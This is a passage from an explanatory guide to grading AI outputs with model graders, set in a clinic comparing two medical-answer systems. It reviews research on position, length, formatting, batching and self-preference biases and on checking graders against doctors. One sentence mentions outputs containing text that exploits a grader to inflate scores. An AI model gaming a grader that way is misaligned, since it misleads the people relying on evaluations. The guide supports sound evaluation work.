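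A scale that gave nearly everything a 7 would also produce many ties and few reversals, so these results alone could mean that separate scoring is insensitive. A further test by Tripathi and colleagues makes that less likely. They paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually picked the better answer. When the worse answer was made more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in side-by-side comparisons, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but stayed about the same with separate scores.

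Formatting rules are easy to check in a single answer, but a quality such as clarity has no obvious standard, so separate scoring may have less of an advantage there. The graders are also several generations old, so the 35% and 9% are more useful as a reason to test the clinic's own grader in the same way than as forecasts of its results.

Features other than style can also matter more in a direct choice. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, describes an earlier experiment in which language models compared the résumés of a man and a woman with equal qualifications. The models chose the woman more often, but rated the two almost equally when they evaluated each résumé alone. This may be because a preference too small to change most scores can still decide many close choices.

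Comparing more than two answers at once adds another problem, because the order of any two can depend on the others. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank sets of three answers, then replaced one answer and checked the order of the other two. The order reversed in 7–17% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the replaced answer. Some reversals may be ordinary instability, since the researchers don't report ranking the unchanged sets again. Even so, if the clinic later ranks a third system alongside the first two, A and B may not stay in the same order.

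### Other answers in the same prompt

A model grader's scores aren't independent if one prompt contains many outputs. Teams often batch outputs this way to avoid paying for the same instructions each time. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested the effect on three tasks of 2,000 items each: judging whether comments were harmful, marking short science answers and giving star ratings to reviews. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in three random groupings, each with 25 items per prompt.

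In one example, a model marked a student's answer as correct when it judged the answer alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. Regrouping the items at random changed 11–22% of decisions about harm and science answers. Trivial changes to the prompt (renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction) changed at most 8.4%. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions. Only 3–4% of star ratings changed, probably because most reviews make it clear whether the writer was satisfied.

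These changes had little effect on accuracy. One standard measure is how well the scores separate items that people labelled differently. For the five smaller models, it changed by between −0.033 and +0.010 when items were judged in batches instead of alone. A new batch corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong, so overall accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

Batching can also shift scores overall. Gemma-4-E4B marked 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them alone and 31% when it judged them in batches. If the clinic scored System A's answers alone and System B's in batches, a shift like this would be a differential bias. Putting all of System A's answers in one prompt and all of System B's in another is also risky, because the two systems' answers would have different neighbours.

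Replacing the verdicts the grader had already written in a batch with those from another batch changed 7–23% of its decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. The influence of earlier verdicts resembles the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found with old scores.

Repeating the judgment only partly solves the problem. When Xie and Alanwar had the grader judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, 52–60% of the verdict changes between groupings remained. A majority over 15 different batches still disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8–18% of cases. Judging items alone isn't necessarily more accurate, but it gives each answer the same conditions. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items alone and suggest storing the processed instructions for reuse, which recovers most of the saving from batching.

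The neighbours in this experiment were unrelated items, not rival answers to the same question, and most of the measured effect came from order and position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that context matters than that contrast effects occur. Xie and Alanwar cite one experiment that found contrast effects when models judged the relevance of documents. They also cite research from 1965 in which people rated items relative to the range they saw.

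Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied a situation closer to the clinic's. Six model graders rated the same answer twice, once alone and once with six people's views on the question. Seeing those views moved different graders' ratings in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix all of them.

Their study also found a weakness in separate scoring. Graders who weren't given the correct answer rated known-correct responses 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time. When the prompt included the correct answer, they did so 97.5% of the time. As with Hsee's dictionaries, the scorer needed a standard, and a verified answer provides one without showing the scorer another system's answer.

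### How often separate scores and comparisons agree

If separate scores and side-by-side comparisons both measured the same thing well, they would usually favour the same answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers to each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. Thirteen model graders scored each answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the comparison.

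Separate scoring and direct comparison agreed on 46–78% of easy pairs and 20–42% of hard ones, depending on the grader. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent on both. Feng and colleagues suggest that graders have a poorly calibrated internal scale when they score answers separately, and that comparing answers gives them a more reliable basis for judgment.

Ties are probably responsible for much of the low agreement on hard pairs. Without ties in either method, 20% agreement would mean that a grader's scores contradicted its own comparisons four times out of five, which is hard to believe. More likely, the grader gave many similar answers equal scores but picked a winner when comparing them, or scored them differently but called the comparison a tie. The researchers define agreement without specifying how equal scores count.

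Side-by-side verdicts weren't a stable standard either. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, verdicts were inconsistent on 7–28% of easy pairs and 25–57% of hard ones, partly because of position bias. Verdicts from 20 graduate students were inconsistent on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones, but different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people.

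Feng and colleagues think graders change their criteria to suit the answers in front of them, a behavior they call situational preference. To test this, they had a grader write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. Inconsistency between the two answer orders fell by 16%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a logical ranking fell by 11%. Shifting criteria may explain part of the problem, but most of it remained. The rubric may also have helped because the grader spent more effort on the question.

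Each method therefore trades one kind of error for another:

| Method | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | Contrast with a rival's answer, distraction by style, criteria that shift from pair to pair | Severity and drift, uneven treatment of a shared fault, ties that hide small differences |
| Side-by-side comparison | Severity and drift, uneven treatment of a shared fault | Position bias, more weight on style, dependence on which answers appear together |
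| Many outputs in one prompt | None reliably, though it costs less | Dependence on the neighbours, their order and the grader's earlier verdicts |

A comparison also can't show the clinic whether the winner is good enough. If both answers are dangerous, one will still win or the two will tie. Separate scores can show that both fail.

### Scores from different scorers

Subtracting one system's scores from another's when each was scored separately makes sense only if both sets of scores are on the same scale. Sunkavalli's essay graders showed that a shared rubric and score range don't guarantee this.

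In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers use the same numerical scale, but papers on different topics go to groups of reviewers that only partly overlap.

The conference accepted 29.6% of papers with an average score of about 5. It accepted 52.6% of these papers in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest. This eightfold ratio exaggerates the usual difference between topics because it compares the extremes of 55 topics. With roughly 80 papers per topic, chance alone would separate the top and bottom five by about 19 percentage points, but the actual gap was 46. Acceptance rates also change from year to year. Within 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was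 6.2 percentage points.

Topic still helped to predict acceptance after Xu and colleagues controlled for score and year. This could mean that reviewers in some fields are harsher, but the people who make the final decisions also read the written reviews and may have good reasons to treat two papers with the same score differently. Either way, a 5 in one field doesn't lead to the same decision as a 5 in another, and nothing in the public process links the two scales.

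Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to link the scores of different reviewer groups. Every group can score the same anchor papers, some trained reviewers can work in several groups, or the conference can adjust the scores statistically afterwards. If one doctor scored all of System A's answers and another scored all of System B's, the clinic could use the first method by having both doctors score the same ten extra answers. If the second doctor averaged 0.5 points lower on those ten, the clinic would add 0.5 to that doctor's other scores.

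Ten answers give only a rough correction. If the gap between the doctors' scores has a standard deviation of 0.9 points across answers, the correction has a standard error of about 0.28 points, which is larger than many differences the clinic might want to detect. The correction also assumes that the second doctor is equally harsh on good and bad answers.

Dividing the work by question is simpler. Each doctor scores both systems' answers to 20 of the 40 questions, with the paired answers far apart in the pile. If one doctor is consistently harsher than the other, that difference cancels when the clinic subtracts one system's score from the other's. For the same reason, the clinic should rescore both systems' answers if a developer updates the model grader or someone edits the rubric during the project.

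### A small lead, and a second result

Suppose the clinic has scored all 80 answers separately from 1 to 10. It subtracts System B's score from System A's on each question and gets 40 differences, with a mean of 0.20 points and a standard deviation of 0.9. The uncertainty in the mean is

standard error = 0.9 / √40 ≈ 0.142

95% interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.142 ≈ −0.08 to 0.48

System A is ahead, but the result is compatible with anything from a slight lead for System B to a lead of almost half a point for System A. If the observed difference stayed the same, the clinic would need about 78 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

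Calculating the interval from the score differences on each question makes it much narrower than treating the systems as two unrelated groups, because subtraction removes the difficulty that both systems face on the same question. Suppose each system's scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, mostly because some questions are harder than others. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give an interval from about −0.46 to 0.86. Subtraction doesn't remove a scorer's bias toward one system, and the interval doesn't measure that bias.

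The clinic makes no further changes to this result and has a second doctor compare the answers. This doctor hasn't seen any scores, doesn't know which system wrote which answer, and sees the two answers to each question in random order. The doctor prefers System A on 23 questions and System B on 9, and calls the other 8 ties. If the systems were equally good and each of the 32 choices that weren't ties were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

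The next table shows how the two sets of judgments fit together.

| Invented example | Doctor prefers A | Tie | Doctor prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has the higher score | 15 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Equal scores | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| B has the higher score | 2 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 9 | 40 |

The two methods give the same verdict on 27 questions, or 68%. If the clinic leaves out every question with a tie on either side, the methods agree on 22 of 25, or 88%. How ties are treated can therefore change an agreement rate by 20 points even when the judgments stay the same.

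Much of the new information comes from the 12 questions with equal scores, where the doctor preferred System A six times and System B once. Adding a point afterward to the preferred answer in each of those seven cases would make the scores depend on the comparison, so reporting both would count the doctor's preferences twice. It would also make an uncertain result look firm, raising System A's lead from 0.20 to about 0.33, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.63.

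The clinic should report both results as they are. The separate scores put System A ahead by 0.20 points, with an interval that includes zero, and the blinded comparison favours System A by 23 to 9. Both results come from the same questions and answers, so they aren't independent. The comparison makes it more likely that System A is better but doesn't show by how many points, since a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

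The doctor's reasons can show what the scores missed. If System A won most of the tied questions because it sounded more confident, the clinic should give the comparison less weight. If it won because it explained what to do after a missed dose, the rubric may need a criterion for that advice. The clinic can add the criterion to the next version and test it on new questions, leaving the original 40 pairs of scores unchanged.

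## Model graders' preferences for position, length, style and their own outputs

A model grader could have compared the clinic's 40 pairs of answers instead of the second doctor, but it might prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt, its length, its formatting or the model that wrote it. Any of these preferences can become a differential bias, since two systems rarely write at the same length or in the same style.

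Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named three of these biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better, and self-enhancement bias, now usually called self-preference, is a preference for the grader's own answers. Their tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 clearly showed the first two but could not settle whether the third existed.

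*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to 12 biases, adding ones such as favouring the majority's opinion, trusting a claim because it cites an authority, and overlooking bad reasoning behind a correct result. Its framework, CALM, uses a language model to change one feature of an answer or prompt without changing the answer's correctness, then checks whether the grader's verdict changes. The verdict may also change for a good reason, such as a longer version being clearer, so a good test needs to check the quality of the edited answer and grade the unedited one again. Outputs can also contain text that exploits a grader to raise the score without improving the work.

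### Position

To isolate position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Each grader then judged every pair in both orders.

| Grader | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
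| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Part of Claude-v1's preference was for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer only 11.2% of the time and the second 28.7%.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose that a grader's preference for System A's answer over System B's is the sum of three parts:

preference with A first = quality gap + style gap + position

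preference with A second = quality gap + style gap − position

Swapping the order of two answers and averaging the results cancels the effect of position, leaving the quality gap plus the style gap. Swapping can't remove a preference for length, formatting or the grader's own writing, because those features move with the answer.

Suppose a grader compares the clinic's 40 pairs in both orders.

| Invented example | Questions |
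|---|---|
| Chooses System A both times | 14 |
| Chooses System B both times | 10 |
| Chooses whichever answer is first | 12 |
| Chooses whichever answer is second | 4 |

System A would win 26 to 14 if its answers always came first, and lose 18 to 22 if they always came second. Zheng and colleagues used a conservative rule that counts a win only when the same system wins in both orders, which here gives 14 wins for A, 10 for B and 16 ties. Randomizing the order needs only one call per pair and would give A an expected 22 wins to B's 18. Both methods leave A four wins ahead, but neither would reveal it if five of B's ten consistent wins came from its neat headings.

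Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested position bias in five later models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiments ran from April to June 2025 and used pairs that deserved a tie, with this measure:

bias score = share of verdicts for the target − share of verdicts against it

A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the grader chose the target every time. For position, the target was the first of two identical answers, and no grader's score exceeded 0.04. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible.

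That conclusion is too strong, because identical answers are an easy case. The graders that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also called identical answers a tie, yet favoured the first of two similar ones. Order still mattered in Soumik's own results on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. When the models judged each pair in both orders and Soumik counted disagreements as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%. Some of these reversals may be chance, but Feng and colleagues (see the last section) also found many inconsistent verdicts after a swap, especially between similar answers. The clinic should therefore keep having its grader judge each pair in both orders.

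Another option is to show the grader examples of good judgments. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made calls four times as expensive. Scoring each output separately avoids this kind of position bias, although the order of levels and criteria in the rubric can still affect the scores.

### Length

Length is harder to isolate because a longer answer often contains more useful information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%).

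Soumik used two kinds of pairs. In 50 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded a short answer without adding new facts, so a grader that prefers length should choose the longer version. In the other 25, a program had cut a good answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

| Grader | Preference for the longer answer (bias score) | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
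|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five graders could usually recognise a complete answer, but three also rewarded padding. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for shorter answers is less certain than its score of −0.12 suggests, since that is a margin of only six verdicts in 50. In 16 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored preferences by actual length. Still, the results are a good reason not to apply the same length correction to every grader.

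None of the remedies reduced length bias across all the graders, and some made it worse. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step before its verdict, its length-bias score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from −0.12 to +0.14 under a remedy that combined reasoning, a rubric and a swap. Tapwal and colleagues found a similar effect with padded summaries when they gave graders a list of criteria.

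A team can instead correct for length afterwards. Soumik cites the length-controlled win rates of Dubois and colleagues, which adjust comparison results for differences in length. But if System A's answers are longer because they include the warning signs System B leaves out, the correction may remove part of a real advantage. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, allows for this. It compares how often the grader and human judges prefer the longer answer, and counts only the grader's extra preference as bias.

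Length can raise a model grader's score even when the answer is irrelevant. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on clinical answers in which long responses still received high scores after researchers matched them with unrelated questions. A clinic could easily run this check by pairing a few long answers with the wrong questions. If the grader still scores them well, a length correction would be pointless, because the grader isn't assessing whether answers address the question.

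### Style

The largest bias in Soumik's tests was for formatting. Each of 50 pairs had the same content in markdown, with headings, bold text and bullet points, and in plain prose. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the scores don't depend on position.

| Grader | Preference for markdown (bias score) | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
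| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, which would also explain why the preference was generally weaker for creative writing. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for four of the graders and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so format made no clear difference to them. Two people, one of them the researcher, are weak evidence about readers in general, but the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro (97% against 57%) is too large to dismiss.

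Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias most consistently, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends giving all outputs the same formatting before scoring, or telling the grader to ignore formatting, but does not report testing either approach.

Removing the formatting seems sensible for factual criteria, since bullet points don't make a claim about two medicines more correct. The clinic should keep the formatting when grading clarity, because patients will read the formatted answers. It could have the grader check facts in plain text and ask patients which layout they find easier to follow. Scoring each answer alone should also help, since Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive or elaborate rewriting changed far fewer results when graders did this.

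### Remedies and agreement with people

Soumik compared a plain grading prompt with eight remedies and reported the main results for four of them. The table shows how often the graders' verdicts matched human ones on 400 MT-Bench pairs. "Combined" means a single prompt with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, with each pair graded in both orders.

| Grader | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
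|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Testing four remedies on each of five graders gives 20 comparisons with the plain prompt. Even if no remedy worked, about one comparison in 20 would have a p-value below 0.05. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

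After the correction, the gains from the combined remedy remain clearly significant for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4's gain from reasoning alone is significant in a regression that accounted for differences between questions (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004). Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from swapping and Llama's gain from the combined remedy looked significant only before the correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear gain, though the test could have missed an improvement smaller than 4 or 5 points.

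In Soumik's main result, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined remedy beat more expensive graders at about a fifteenth of the cost. The saving is real, but Flash's 1.5-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was well within the margin of error.

Some of the gains may come more from added ties than from reduced bias. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while most graders given a plain prompt did so for 3–4%. Swapping creates ties, so it can raise agreement by bringing a grader's share of ties closer to the human share. This wouldn't explain Claude Sonnet 4's improvement, because it already called 24% of pairs ties and agreed with people more often when it called fewer.

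A second benchmark, LLMBar, pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that has superficial appeal. Swapping the order of the answers lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama, because the tie rule discarded some correct verdicts. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%. The combined remedy lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points, twice the loss from swapping alone, so the clinic can't assume that combining remedies is safer.

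A remedy can also improve a grader's agreement with people without reducing its bias. With the combined remedy, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A team that adopts a remedy should therefore test both agreement and the bias it wants to reduce.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A model grader may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. Zheng and colleagues compared graders' verdicts with human ones and found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers couldn't determine whether the models were biased towards their own answers, because they had limited data and no easy way to put an answer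 into another model's style without changing its quality.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also used human votes as the standard. They measured whether a grader recognised its own good answers more reliably than its rivals':

bias = P(picks its own answer, when people do) − P(picks the rival's answer, when people do)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 comparisons where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 where they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models, three of which undervalued their own answers. However, GPT-4's answers were usually better, so the 278 comparisons it lost probably include many close calls and some careless human votes. Even a fair grader would agree with people less often in such cases.

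A newer study avoids comparing different answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions that practising physicians had asked about patient care. The same eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the answer's own model

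If the other graders rank an answer 3.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 1.5. Every grader judges the same text, so writing well does not by itself raise a model's measured self-preference.

The graders were two models from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra), Anthropic's Claude (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), Google's Gemini (3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash) and Qwen (3.5-122B and 3.8-27B). All eight favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The bias averaged 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In simulated consultations with patients, it was 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation.

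The figure of 1.22 is slightly larger than the number of places a grader moves its own answer. When a grader moves its own answer up one place, it pushes the other seven down by an average of one-seventh of a place. The other graders do the same, so the measured bias is 8/7 of the actual move, which would be about 1.07 places. The graders also had to produce a strict ranking, so a small preference could move an answer past several others of nearly equal quality.

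More important, the measure removes differences in quality but not differences of opinion. A model that follows a particular guideline when answering a question about a patient may apply the same guideline when grading, and so give its own answer a higher score. This affects a ranking in the same way as a preference for its own text, but the cause is different. The study has no human verdicts to show which graders were right.

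Ansari and colleagues found that model graders still preferred their own outputs when the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this preference by 0.094 places, and removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate it.

Not every study finds a general pattern of self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for its graders to give their own model families lower failure rates. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier measurements mistook poor judgment for favouritism. A grader that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer, but it might be just as likely to choose a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Correcting for this reduced measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems by an average of 98.76%, and five of 11 models showed none. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU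 benchmark, however, seven of the 11 still showed a clear self-preference.

*PRIMEAPE* handles the same problem by measuring how much more a grader favors a related model's answers than people do, then subtracting the same figure for six unrelated graders. Most pairs of graders and related models still showed a positive bias. Together, these results suggest that self-preference isn't entirely due to better answers or weak graders, though its size depends heavily on the task and the control.

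### Objective criteria

A grader should have less room for favouritism when a criterion is purely factual, such as "The answer contains no commas". Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on two benchmarks where a program can determine the right verdict. IFEval has instructions such as the one about commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests the code must pass. Twelve models answered the questions and graded the results.

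The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often a grader wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = wrong passes for its own outputs / wrong passes for unrelated models' outputs

Both parts are rates. If a grader wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

Objective yes/no criteria did not remove the bias. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 graders had a ratio above 1, though the result was statistically clear for only two. On LiveCodeBench, eight had a ratio clearly above 1. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

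GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% correct despite its high ratio. A grader that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' has a ratio of 20. GPT-5 also writes good code, so its remaining mistakes may be subtle. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared outputs that were about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains more of its result.

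In programming, a model may also overrate its own code because it repeats an error, not because it favours its own work. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing code may misinterpret it in the same way when grading that code. The repeated error still gives one system an advantage when two are compared.

The researchers compared yes/no criteria, a direct score and side-by-side comparison on IFEval, using only open-weight graders. Self-preference was much stronger in side-by-side comparison than with the other two methods, which showed roughly similar levels. One likely reason is that graders recognise their own text more easily when it appears beside another model's. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them at once. This is a small drawback of the single-criterion scoring recommended for the clinic, but that method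 has other advantages.

The results on HealthBench are closer to the clinic's task. GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9, relative to a majority vote of five graders and after adjusting for each grader's general severity. Llama 4 Maverick and Scout graded their own failures more strictly than other models'. The majority vote can be wrong, and it included models related to the graders. When the researchers left the model related to GPT-5 out of the vote, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

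Self-preference was stronger on criteria that carry a penalty and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. The clinic's "Invents a fact" criterion carries a penalty, and its "Says when to seek care" criterion resembles an emergency referral. If the grader is related to either system, a doctor should check the verdicts on these two criteria first.

### Capability and reasoning

A more capable grader might be expected to judge its own work more fairly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this with 20 models and 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, and the researchers subtracted a baseline from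 comparisons that didn't include its own answers:

self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − baseline rate

Before this test, a model also had to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality, because a model that chose at random would otherwise look fair.

More capable models often had as much self-preference as weaker ones, and sometimes more. Similarly, Pombal and colleagues found that their most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench also had the largest ratio there, and Ansari and colleagues found that their stronger and cheaper models all favoured their own outputs.

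The weak point is that some pairs of answers counted as "equal" must have differed in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable given that Yang and colleagues had chosen difficult cases for this check.

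Their remedy, comparing the two answers on separate qualities instead of overall, reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Longer reasoning is less promising. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before grading IFEval answers. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio was between 1.5 and 1.7 at every setting.

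### Familiar text and recognition

How can a grader favour its own answer when nobody has told it who wrote it? Wataoka and colleagues suggest that it prefers familiar text. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model finds each successive token likely:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of one in four, the answer's perplexity is 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it chose those tokens itself.

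For most of the six models the researchers could test, lower perplexity raised an answer's chance of winning more than it did with human judges. For four of the six, answers with similar perplexity did about equally well whether or not the grader had written them, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, so this explanation is only a guess in its case.

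Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity wasn't enough to explain their results. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs on LiveCodeBench, open-weight graders still wrongly passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models', though the ratio was only 1.03 on HealthBench. Recognition made a larger difference on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a grader correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because a distinctive style could make an output both easier to recognise and more appealing to the grader.

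### Related models and preference leakage

A grader can also favour models that resemble it. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed answers from the related model GPT-oss-120B about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. Family preference was weaker on HealthBench, where the ratio was 1.37 for GPT-5 and below 1 for all the Llama and Claude graders. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that handle images as well as text and found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

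A grader's relationship to the model it grades isn't always visible from their names. Developers often train one model on another's text, and the new model may pick up the older one's habits. If the older model then grades the new one, it can reward those habits, an effect known as preference leakage. Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that graders favoured models trained on the graders' own synthetic data. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) lists three relationships that can cause preference leakage: the grader and the model that wrote the training data are the same, one descends from the other, or both belong to one family. It also notes that most laboratories don't disclose their training sources, so outsiders may be unable to rule out the problem.

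The clinic should ask both suppliers which model their system uses and whether that model was trained on another model's outputs. It should then choose a grader that, as far as it can tell, is unrelated to either system. A panel of graders from different families can reduce self-preference, but its members may make the same errors.

If the clinic already has scores from a related grader, it can compare them with scores from an unrelated grader and a doctor.

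| Invented example | System A | System B | System A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader related to System A | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated grader | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Doctor | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The related grader puts System A's lead 0.5 points higher than the doctor does, while the unrelated grader puts it 0.1 points lower. The clinic should calculate an uncertainty interval for the 0.5-point difference before treating it as bias, then read the answers that contribute most to it. The difference may come from a familiar style, or from a medical judgment that the doctor would accept on a second look.

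The clinic also has to test the exact version of the grader it uses. The eight graders in the study by Ansari and colleagues are much newer than Soumik's five. The clinic therefore can't assume that Soumik's figures for position, length and formatting, or the LiveCodeBench ratios for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hold for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. A few dozen pairs that differ only in order, padding or formatting would be enough to detect a preference as large as the strongest ones Soumik found.

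## Checking scorers against experts and correcting their scores

A grader can pass every bias test in the last section and still miss a dangerous dose, so the clinic also has to check the grader's scores against experts' scores.

### Letting experts score first

The clinic first chooses a sample of answers for its doctors to score. The sample should cover both systems and the full range of the grader's scores, because a small random draw may contain very few bad answers. At least two doctors then score every answer in the sample with the grader's rubric. They don't know which system wrote each answer, and they don't see the grader's scores or each other's.

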